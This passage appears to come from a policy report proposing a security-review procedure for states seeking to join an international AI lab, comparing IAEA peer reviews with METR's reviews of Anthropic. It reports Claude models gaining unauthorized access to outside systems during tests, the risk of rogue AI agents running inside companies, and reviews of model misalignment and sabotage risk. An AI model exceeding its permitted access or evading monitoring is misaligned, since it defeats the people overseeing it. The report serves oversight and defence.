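| Level | Attackers | Resources for one operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
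| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable institutions, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A security level works like a published design basis threat, the description of the attackers a host must defend against. IPPAS reviewers may not see the host's description, so they check how the host wrote it. The members of a joint lab could publicly require anyone holding the weights to reach level 4, and reviewers could judge a candidate against that requirement.

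Belfield expects that companies aiming for the top two levels may need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies. The members therefore have a reason to review the state even if a company would hold the weights. Belfield's 2024 estimate that no company had reached level 3 is too old to describe companies today.

The scale may also be going out of date. It rates attackers partly by the size of their team, and AI can now do some of a team's work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. One person with such a model may be far more dangerous than the lone attackers at levels 1 and 2. Members that adopted the five levels would have to keep revising the assumptions behind them.

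RAND's security levels are not binding, whereas IPPAS recommendations can be based on an international convention. The closest legal duty for AI is probably in the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Under a voluntary EU code of practice from July 2025, providers should also state which attackers, including insiders, they intend to stop.

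The British government published a code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards body, issued a technical specification based on it that April. Both set a baseline for AI systems in general, so a company could follow them carefully and still have its model weights stolen by a foreign intelligence service.

In September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. They have since agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is due to write its own standards, so they could differ between companies.

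Reviewers need an agreed standard to back up their findings. An IPPAS team that discovers a missed exercise can cite the guidance that calls for one every year. Suppose reviewers find that forty people at a candidate state's data center can download the model weights. They may be sure that this is too many, but the candidate could fairly ask which rule it breaks. The members could avoid this dispute by setting a limit in the lab's rules before any state applies.

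### States, companies and data centers

Companies run many nuclear plants and IPPAS teams visit them, so private ownership alone is not a new problem. But a nuclear operator needs a license, so the host government has officials who know the site and can order changes. Many governments have no comparable authority over AI companies. Belfield thinks rules for frontier AI could focus on the world's five to ten largest companies, which implies that most candidate states would have no frontier developer.

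Suppose an applicant state plans to keep the lab's model weights in a data center that an American cloud company runs on its territory. The government can show reviewers its laws and the fence around the site, but only the company has records of how its engineers in other countries log in to the machines. The company might refuse to share those records, and the US government might object too. The review would then miss the route that a thief working over the network is most likely to use.

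A review of the state would still have plenty to examine.

| Subject | What reviewers could ask | Useful evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff vetting | Who decides that someone may work with the weights, and when do they check that person again? | Clearance files with the names removed |
| Protection of secrets | Does the law punish someone who copies model weights or leaks research? | Past investigations and their outcomes |
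| Data center rules | Who sets the security rules, and can an inspector order a company to fix a fault? | Inspection reports and the orders that followed |
| Incident response | Who must report a theft, to whom, and how fast? | Records of exercises and real incidents |

These subjects resemble the state-level half of the IPPAS computer security module. They are also the areas where a government can fix problems without a company's permission, and they matter even for a state that would send researchers to the lab but hold no model weights at home.

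Belfield describes a fuller national system that might require companies to tell the government how they protect their weights, report their large data centers, and send auditors regular usage reports. An auditor could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an unreported training run might answer late, and the auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use. A candidate with such a system could give reviewers a much more convincing list of its data centers than one that had to rely on companies to answer honestly.

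A candidate with no frontier developer may have a clean security record only because it has never held anything a capable thief wanted, so members should give that record very little weight. But such a candidate could build a new site to the lab's rules, which is often easier than upgrading an old one to meet them.

The AI models are themselves a possible insider threat. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of this problem by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment," in which AI agents inside a company run without its knowledge or permission. Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

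Better vetting of employees would not have prevented those incidents. Reviewers of an AI data center would need to ask which files an AI agent can read, where it can send them, and who would notice. The METR pilot's design was also useful. It assessed four companies on the same subject over the same month, so no company could pick a subject that suited it. The EU's reviews of a single nuclear topic prevent this in the same way.

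### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders already review AI companies by invitation, and these reviews are the best evidence of what reviewers might learn from a candidate state that consents to a review. Anthropic has argued in several published risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed parts of those reports.

The clearest example is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report and described their review as relatively lightweight. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than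 the public evidence suggested.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk in July 2026 was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

This favorable conclusion will expire as the models improve, and a government that read only the conclusion might rely on it for too long. An entry review should therefore give the reason for every favorable judgment. Otherwise, a summary would not show whether a site can stop a thief or whether nobody has tried to steal from it.

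Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

METR had much better access in a second project that autumn. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the staffing and interviews.

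| | Review of misalignment risk, October 2026 | Assessment of research speed, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, about 15 staff interviews and the internal risk report |
| Effort | "Relatively lightweight" | The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto or redact | Could redact non-public information |
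| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Main conclusion | Risk low, mainly because of limited capabilities | Models probably improving about twice as fast as before |

The reviewers who saw more could publish a smaller share of their evidence. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and research speed is an unusually sensitive subject for a company with competitors. Anthropic said its redactions aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A candidate state would worry about its own secrets in a similar way, so the most informative reviews for a joint lab would probably be the hardest to publish.

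METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell roughly how much is missing, which they cannot do from an IPPAS press release. A joint lab could copy this rule with almost no loss of security.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what a private version can add. In its public August report, Anthropic called the gain in research speed from AI significant but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but a reader would probably have pictured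 a number well below 1.97.

Earlier reviews show other ways to check what a host withholds. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers redacted and unredacted drafts so they could compare them. In a March 2026 review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage important work, METR (2026) read five passages withheld from the public, asked more than two dozen questions, and judged the redactions against four criteria. A joint lab's reviewers could check a candidate's redactions in the same ways.

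Outside reviewers also catch ordinary mistakes. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey about the model. It also criticized the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. METR judged that the report did not support its conclusion, and that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

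METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A team that relies only on the host's documents can find flaws in the host's argument but may not be able to tell whether the conclusion is true despite them. This is a good reason to let reviewers of a candidate state run some tests of their own.

METR published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what changed after Anthropic revised its report. IPPAS drafts stay private, so outsiders cannot make that comparison.

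Preparing for a review can be useful in itself, as with the IRRS self-assessment. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins and found three incidents. While assembling material to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic might not have found it without METR's review. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and examined 9.2 million of them more closely, but found no other case as serious.

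### Auditors and checks on security

More outside reviews of AI companies are planned. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the accord's signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Each has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each should have an internal safety team and a roadmap for technical controls. The companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January.

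The auditors may have little to audit at first, because their deadline falls a month before the one for minimum standards, and Stan reports that no date exists for finishing the work. The pledges are also voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That fairly describes the enforcement, though a company that publicly promised to hire an auditor would find it awkward to dismiss that auditor after a bad report.

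The published deadlines do not mention protecting model weights from theft. METR's reviews of Anthropic also deal mostly with what the models might do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for instance, covers model weight security in a subsection of an appendix about monitoring how staff use the models. There appears to be no public outside review of whether a frontier developer could keep out a foreign intelligence service, which is the review that would be most useful to a joint lab.

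Commercial security audits are closer in subject. AI companies commonly hold certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, and the auditor mainly checks whether it manages its risks systematically. An IPPAS team works in a similar way, and the two methods have much the same weakness. A candidate could offer such certificates as supporting evidence, but members should not accept them in place of a review.

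### Finding reviewers

The METR assessment of research speed took about 138 person-days (2.5 people × 11 weeks × 5 days a week). A nine-person IPPAS team working for ten days spends 90 person-days reviewing a country's nuclear security. The METR assessment therefore took about 50% more work, though it covered only one question at one company.

Even so, the total work might be manageable. If a joint lab reviewed ten members and one candidate every year at 138 person-days each, it would need about 1,500 person-days, or seven people working full time. Finding seven people whom every government would accept is much harder.

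Suppose 60 people in the world have the right skills. If half of them work for companies that compete with the lab, 30 remain. If the candidate state distrusts the governments of half of those, 15 remain. If a third of these are free on the right dates, the team has five members. The numbers are invented, but each step is realistic.

Rivalry between states is a bigger problem in an AI security review than in a nuclear one. Learning how a reactor is guarded doesn't give a reviewer's country any plutonium, but a reviewer at an AI lab might learn a training method that saves their country months of research, without copying a file. A security review doesn't have to cover training methods, so the members could limit this risk by keeping reviewers out of research discussions. Reviewers would still learn where the model weights are and how the candidate defends them.

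Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be expert and independent. They should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The company has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and it also works with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

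Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the rules for accountants.

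The point about authority is correct, and it also applies to every IAEA mission. The social ties are a reason for caution, but METR has twice told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate, which a captured reviewer usually wouldn't do. METR's only payment for assessing research speed was free use of Anthropic's models. Social ties may be hard to avoid in a young field where most of the experts have worked together. Members could reduce the effect of these ties by adding security specialists from banking, defense or telecommunications, who know how thieves get into networks and have no social ties to AI companies.

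Repeatable tests would help too. EconoTimes notes that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, considers such tests and expertise important, along with access. If one team finds that a dismissed employee's account still works, a second team from other countries can repeat the check, so members don't have to rely as much on the first team's judgment or impartiality.

### New models and old reports

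IPPAS follow-ups come three to five years after the first mission. METR's reviews of Anthropic covered three successive groups of models in about a year: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in October 2025, Opus 4.6 in spring 2026, and the models of July 2026 that autumn. If two new groups appeared each year, there would be six to ten before an IPPAS-style follow-up.

Even quick reviews fall behind new models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. The delay mattered more in the next review in the series. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR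 published this on 5 November, 16 weeks later, when a warning might still be useful but was no longer very early.

Some parts of a state's security go out of date faster than others. A good vetting law or a well-built fence may last ten years, so a review of them could be nearly as slow as the IAEA's. The attackers' skills and the value of the weights change much faster. Suppose a candidate reaches RAND's level 3 and joins when the weights are worth $5 million to a thief. Level 3 may be enough if stealing them would cost $10 million. If a new model a year later is worth $500 million, the same operation would be well worth its cost, and level 3 is no longer enough even though the candidate has broken no rule and let nothing decline.

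Reviews at fixed intervals suit AI badly. It would be better to review sites when they are about to receive a new and much more capable model. Members could review subjects that change slowly, such as national law, less often and save the scarce reviewers for the computers.

### The "IAEA for AI"

Most of the published debate about an "IAEA for AI" is about an agency with inspection powers rather than advisory missions. Rost, for example, classifies the IAEA model as "treaty-based inspection." Some of the best-known arguments therefore have little to do with an entry review.

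Belfield's case for such an agency rests largely on chips. Frontier training needs huge, expensive and visible data centers, and one to three companies control many steps in the chip supply chain, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export controls. Governments could therefore withhold chips from states that refused oversight. The agency would begin by testing frontier models, build on the existing network of government AI safety institutes, agree on safeguards, and later monitor compliance and try out inspections. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy.

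Belfield concedes that the case would be weaker if developers could spread training over many smaller sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed. Inspectors would then have to find facilities much smaller than a giant data center.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the main objections to the comparison. These objections do not apply equally to both kinds of review.

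| Objection | Inspections under a treaty | Invited review of AI security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI has many uses across the economy | Serious, because inspectors must separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones | Minor, because the weights need protection whatever their use |
| AI is digital and hard to detect | Serious, because a state could hide a project | Moderate, because the host shows its sites but could leave some off the list |
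| Private companies do much of the work | Serious | Serious, especially if the company is foreign |
| Experts disagree about the risks | Serious, because states must agree on what to forbid | Minor, because states can agree that theft is bad |
| AI develops quickly and unpredictably | Serious | Serious, because reports go out of date |

Hatz replies to the critics that comparing nuclear technology with AI can be useful even where they differ, because we can learn from working out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This seems right for peer-review missions. Their confidentiality rules and slow follow-ups would transfer poorly to AI, but their practice of comparing documents, interviews and direct observation would transfer well.

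Ding (2024), a historical study that Hatz discusses, examined American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. It found that sharing the more complex safety and security technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. This problem would be worse in an entry review, because members would most want a thorough review of the candidates they trust least, and those candidates would have the most reason to fear what the reviewers might learn.

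Boudreaux and co-authors (2025) examined the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. They concluded that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they expect rivals to see similar AI proposals the same way. A candidate might view a review this way if the founding members demand to see its data centers while keeping their own closed. The founders could answer this objection by undergoing the same review first and letting the candidate read the results.

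## A review procedure for a state seeking to join

Planners of joint AI projects have written much more about money and votes than about checking a new member's security. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for a project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Nine founding states would invite all other countries to join. New members would contribute money, goods or services and accept limits on training large models elsewhere, but under the draft they would not have to pass a security review.

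*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized AI powers, with levels of participation from founding member to research partner. *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' plan for a European-led lab, has more detailed rules for admitting and disciplining members. CERN itself, the European particle physics laboratory, sends a task force to check whether an applicant meets its membership criteria.

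The procedure below is an illustration that combines IAEA practice with parts of these proposals. Nobody appears to have tried it.

### Levels of access

An applicant should first state what access it wants, because a state that only wants to use the lab's models needs a much lighter review than one that wants to store the weights.

| Access | What the state gets | What the review covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
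| Use | Its agencies and companies send requests to models that run at the lab's own sites | Who can open an account, and how the state deals with misuse |
| Research | Its staff work at the lab and see unpublished methods | Staff vetting, and the law on leaking secrets |
| Weights | A data center in the country runs a full copy of the model | All of the above, plus each site, its operator and its networks |

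The proposals contain similar divisions. Under the Centre for Future Generations' plan, partial members would work only on less sensitive projects, while full members would also get the models that need the most protection. Belfield describes two ways to share a finished model. The project could run it centrally and let members send requests, or transfer the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country. If it transferred the weights, someone would have to monitor the license holders to stop them from copying them, much as the IAEA monitors the uranium fuel that enrichment plants send to power stations.

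Most members might never need the weights. Abecassis and colleagues expect a partnership to have fewer core facilities than member states, and Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* would put all advanced AI development in a single facility. But a state without a data center can still leak secrets through the people it sends. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy on the Manhattan Project.

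Forethought also suggests encrypting the weights, if technically feasible, and giving each of the nine founders a part. Six founders would have to agree to decrypt them. If each founder had an independent 20 percent chance of having its part stolen in a given year, the chance of six or more being stolen that year would be about 0.3 percent. If all nine held full copies instead, the chance of at least one being stolen would be 1 − 0.8^9, or about 87 percent. However, a data center normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so splitting them mainly protects copies in storage. A flaw in software that all nine founders used could also expose many parts at once.

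### Application and terms

When Estonia wanted to join, CERN decided the political question before the factual one. In June 2018 its Council decided that Estonian membership would in principle be in CERN's interest. Estonia applied that September, and in March 2019 the Council decided, based on a task force's report, that the country met the criteria.

A joint AI lab should use the same order. Otherwise a candidate might reveal its weaknesses to ten governments that then reject it over an unrelated trade dispute.

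The candidate then signs terms that cover short-notice visits, refusals and later reviews. Standard terms with a written list of exceptions seem better than terms negotiated with each candidate, because members can see what each candidate avoided. Negotiation would help a state whose constitution forbids some kinds of search, but a candidate with something the lab badly needs would probably get easier terms. The review has already failed if the exceptions mostly concern the sites that would hold the weights.

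### An advisory visit before the test

A separate team should visit first and give confidential advice, so that the candidate can be open about its problems. None of the advisers could later join the review team, and the candidate would have about four months to fix the problems.

A friendly member state could run this visit. The Centre for Future Generations suggests giving each candidate a "champion," an existing member that acts as its main contact, as in Singapore's Digital Economy Partnership Agreement. A champion probably knows the candidate well and wants it to succeed. But it would also learn the candidate's worst weaknesses and might struggle to vote impartially afterward. A separate office within the lab would be more neutral, but it would compete with the review team for the same few experts. The candidate could reasonably choose between the two, since it takes the risk.

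The advisory visit should be optional, because a state with strong security may not need it. The arrangement is breaking down if members start asking candidates what the advisers found. Another bad sign is a candidate's self-assessment that omits a fault the candidate has just spent heavily on repairing.

### Minimum scope and self-assessment

The members should set a minimum scope for each level of access before any state applies. The candidate can add subjects but cannot remove any. For access to weights, the minimum could include:

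- the laws and agencies that govern data center security and staff vetting
- every site that would hold the weights
- every company whose employees could reach those machines, including from abroad
- two other sites from a complete list

A review of every sensitive site in the country would be more thorough, but it would take much longer and expose secrets unrelated to the lab. A scope tailored to each candidate would waste less time but would be open to bargaining. With a fixed minimum scope, one warning sign is a candidate reclassifying a data center as "military, excluded" shortly after the members announce the review.

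The candidate then assesses itself. This should take three months, rather than the nine or more that an IRRS host usually needs, because the scope is narrower and the technology changes faster. A standard questionnaire makes candidates easier to compare, but they may leave out anything it doesn't cover. A free-form report might reveal more but would be harder to check. The lab could use the questionnaire and also ask the candidate's security staff to describe the three ways they would try to steal the weights. If they mention only foreign hackers and no disloyal employees, the reviewers should examine the risk from employees first.

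### The team

The lab's permanent staff, or secretariat, chooses the reviewers. A state that hosts an IPPAS mission has the power to approve every team member. The same power would give a candidate too much influence over its own test, but a rule that allowed no objections might force the candidate to let in a known spy.

Giving the candidate a limited right to object to reviewers is a fair compromise. It could reject two of the nine within a week without giving a reason. To reject anyone else, it would have to convince a small panel from member states other than its champion. Named substitutes would keep the team from losing its network expertise if the candidate rejected the only two network experts.

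Members should see the objections, and they should worry if the final team comes mostly from the candidate's allies.

### Sites and attack exercises

The review team should visit every site that would hold the model weights and draw the other two sites by lot the day before each visit. A candidate that chose the sites itself would pick its best ones. Letting the reviewers choose would allow them to follow up on suspicions, but they could also use the visit to look at places that interest their own intelligence services. Drawing lots prevents both problems, and its main drawback is that the team may spend a day at an unimportant site.

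Attack exercises are harder to agree on. The team could:

- **Read the candidate's own test records.** This is safe and cheap, but the candidate may have tested only the defenses it was sure of.
- **Watch the candidate's testers attack.** The reviewers choose the scenario and the starting time, so the result means more, and no foreigner has to break into anything.
- **Attack the site themselves.** This gives the best evidence of all, but it teaches foreigners how to break in and could damage systems that other people depend on.

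Having the reviewers watch the candidate's own testers seems the best choice for a first review. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises the possibility of research into how outsiders could verify security measures without seeing the weights. This is easy in an entry review because the candidate does not have the lab's weights yet. The candidate can put a file of random numbers on the machines, and its testers can try to steal that file.

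For example, if the file is one terabyte and the site limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, copying the whole file over the network would take about 22 hours. A security team that noticed within an hour would lose less than 5 percent of the file, while one that noticed the next morning might lose most of it. The exercise therefore measures how quickly the team notices, which no written policy can show. A second tester should also try to walk out with a copy on a disk, because the traffic limit would not prevent that.

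If the defenders catch every attack within minutes, the reviewers should find out whether someone told them the date.

### What the reviewers report, and to whom

The candidate gets the full report. Each member could name two people to read it at the secretariat's offices, while ministers receive a shorter version without details an attacker could use. In a ten-member lab, this would limit the full report to 20 outside readers. The arrangement isn't working if ministers vote without having spoken to the readers their state named.

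The members also have to decide whether the reviewers should recommend admitting or rejecting the candidate. The reviewers understand the findings best, and a clear recommendation is hard to misread. But they cannot judge how much the candidate's money, researchers or chips are worth to the lab, and making a political recommendation will expose them to political pressure. A report with only facts avoids both problems, but it leaves ministers to work out how serious a flaw such as an unmonitored login is.

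A better rule would have the reviewers judge, for each level of access, whether the candidate meets the security standard. They could answer yes, no or "could not tell," and give their reasons and any dissent. For access to model weights, "could not tell" should count as no. If a team often answers "could not tell," the candidate probably withheld too much or the visit was too short.

The reviewers should also mark a finding as blocking access to the weights if an attacker the lab has to withstand could use the weakness it describes to steal them, or if that weakness would prevent anyone from detecting or stopping a theft. Unlike the IAEA's labels, this one depends on how dangerous the weakness is.

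The members should not decide which findings are blocking, because they would be tempted to bargain over that decision to get something else they want. A candidate that thinks the reviewers made a mistake could ask two experts from outside the team to check the facts within 30 days.

### The vote

Under Forethought's draft treaty, excluding a state that is willing to invest and follow the rules takes two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold at least 52 percent, so it alone could block the exclusion of an insecure ally. The Centre for Future Generations is more cautious, suggesting that policies on expansion could need a supermajority of both the full members and the founders.

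The difference is large even if all votes are equal. In a lab with ten members, a two-thirds majority means seven votes. If it takes seven votes to exclude a candidate, four supporters can get it in, but if it takes seven to admit one, four opponents can keep it out. Requiring seven votes to admit is safer because a theft cannot be reversed, but it also lets a few members block a rival for commercial reasons. Opponents should at least have to explain their votes in writing.

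A simple majority could be enough to grant use of the models, while access to research or weights could require seven votes. No majority should be able to grant access to the weights while a blocking finding is open. If members make exceptions for important candidates, later candidates will expect the same.

### An invented candidate with 24 findings

The following calendar is for an invented state that applies for access to weights.

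| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10 January 2028 | The state applies and signs the terms |
| 7–18 February | Advisers visit |
| 2 June | The state submits its self-assessment and a complete list of sites |
| 9 June | The secretariat names nine reviewers, and the state rejects one |
| 3–14 July | The team visits |
| 11 August | The team delivers its report, with 24 findings, six of them blocking |
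| 15 September | The members vote 8 to 2 to admit the state with research access |
| 9–13 July 2029 | A smaller team returns |

The follow-up team finds that the state has closed 20 of the 24 findings, or 83 percent, which is close to the average for IRRS hosts. But two of the four open findings are blocking.

| Blocking finding in 2028 | Status in July 2029 |
| --- | --- |
| Forty people could copy files from the machines meant for the weights | Closed: eight can, and a second person has to approve each copy |
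| Dismissed employees' accounts worked for up to three weeks | Closed: the site cancels them within an hour |
| AI agents could send files to the open internet | Closed: the site has blocked the connection |
| Nobody rechecked staff after hiring them | Closed: yearly checks have begun |
| A cloud company's engineers could log in from abroad, and the government could not see the records | Open: the company has promised the records but not delivered them |
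| The regulator could not order the company to fix a fault | Open: a bill is waiting for a vote in parliament |

The state keeps its research access but does not get the weights. Its agencies have done nearly everything in their power, but a thief who stole one foreign engineer's password could still enter the site without the government noticing. Even if the regulator did notice, it could not order the company to close the connection.

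The percentage of findings closed would be a poor test for admission. Suppose each open blocking finding carries an independent 5 percent yearly risk of theft and each other open finding 0.1 percent. This state's yearly risk is then 1 − (0.95^2 × 0.999^2), or about 10 percent. A second state that closed all six blocking findings but only 10 of the other 18 would have closed 67 percent, and its yearly risk would be 1 − 0.999^8, or about 0.8 percent. A rule requiring 80 percent closure would give the weights to the first state and refuse the second, which is safer.

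The percentage also depends on how the reviewers write the report. If they had combined ten small, closed findings about paperwork into one, the same state would have closed 11 of 15 findings, or 73 percent. An IRRS-style team could instead close the two blocking findings on the basis of progress and confidence, because the company has made a promise and the bill is in parliament. That would raise the original rate to 92 percent without making the site any safer.

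The state should not have to wait another year for a full follow-up. Suppose parliament passes the law in October and the company hands over its records in November. Two reviewers could return for three days in December to read the records and see whether the regulator has used its new power. They should also repeat a few of the July tests, chosen at random, because something else may have gone wrong in the meantime. If the reviewers find no problems, the members can vote on access to the weights.

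### Events that trigger a new review

Members should agree in advance on what would trigger a new review, because after an incident they will be under pressure and the state concerned will have strong reason to argue that the event was minor. The Centre for Future Generations makes a similar argument for its proposed lab, whose governance and security rules would tighten once AI systems passed predefined thresholds.

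| Event | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The lab is about to send a much more capable model | Review the site before delivery |
| A site changes its owner, operator or main network | Send no new weights until reviewers have checked the change |
| A theft, an attempted theft or an unexplained copy | The state reports it within 24 hours, and a team arrives within a week |
| The state weakens a relevant law or cuts its regulator's staff by a fifth | Review the national rules within 90 days |
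| Attackers acquire a method that defeats a common defense | Every member tests that defense |
| A year passes without any of these events | Make a short visit with random checks |

The triggers depend partly on members reporting their own problems. If a member with several large data centers reports no attempted thefts for three years, its monitoring is probably poor.

Review deadlines can also slip. Since 2010, CERN has required associate membership before full membership, so that it can examine a country again after some years of cooperation. Cyprus applied in 2009 and became an associate member in April 2016. The task force was due to check whether Cyprus was meeting its obligations, but the CERN Council extended the deadline by a year at Cyprus's request, and the task force visited in March 2022. A year's delay probably does little harm in particle physics, but an AI lab might release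 two new generations of models in that time. A missed review should therefore automatically stop deliveries of new weights.

### If a member's security lapses

The Centre for Future Generations proposes penalties that escalate from a temporary loss of voting rights to restricted access to sensitive technology and finally to expulsion. For a security problem, the lab should restrict access first, because suspending a state's vote does not stop someone from stealing the model weights it holds.

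Requiring the members to vote before suspending a state's access gives the state a fair hearing, but a thief may have weeks to work. The secretariat could act the same day if it can suspend access alone, but it might overreact or favor one member. It could be allowed to suspend access for 14 days, with the suspension ending then unless the other members vote to extend it. Repeated short extensions for the same ally would suggest that the members are avoiding a decision.

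Cutting off access is easiest when the models run at the lab's own sites, because the secretariat can close the state's accounts. It is much harder when the weights are in the state's own data center. Forethought proposes kill switches that the leaders of every founding state could use to shut down the project's data centers. These could stop a site from running the model but could not erase a copy that someone had already taken. The members would have to assume that such a copy existed and stop sending that state newer models, so that the stolen one gradually lost its value.

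Expulsion should be the last resort, because the state's researchers would leave with what they had learned and might help a rival project. Under Forethought's proposal, non-members that follow certain rules can pay to use some of the models and receive a share of the profits. A similar offer to an expelled state would give it access and income that it could lose by helping a rival.

### The founders might fail too

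The strongest-looking candidate might reasonably ask why it has to meet a standard that the founders have never met. The founders' companies may rely on foreign engineers too, and their parliaments may also be slow to pass laws. Poor security is just as dangerous to the lab in a founder as in a new member.

The founders should therefore undergo the same review before they judge anyone else. The IAEA set a small precedent when it put its own laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria, through an IPPAS mission by 2014. Rivals have also tested verification methods together. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives the example of the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions under a treaty they had signed in 1974. The founders and the first candidate could each try out the review at one site,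 then correct the questions that did not work.

A founder's failure would not be a good reason to admit another weak state. If one of ten members has a 20 percent yearly risk of losing the weights and the other nine have 2 percent each, the lab's total yearly risk is about 33 percent. Adding an eleventh member with a 20 percent risk would raise the total to about 47 percent. Bringing the weak founder up to the standard of the others would instead lower it from 33 percent to about 18 percent.

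A blocking finding is difficult to enforce against a founder that the lab cannot do without. Forethought would put half of the project's computing power in the United States, so cutting off American data centers could halt much of the lab's work. The members could give such a founder a deadline for the repair, send it no new models if it misses the deadline, and move the weights to a safer site in the meantime. If the founders will not accept even this, candidates will have good reason to see the entry review as a way of keeping them out.
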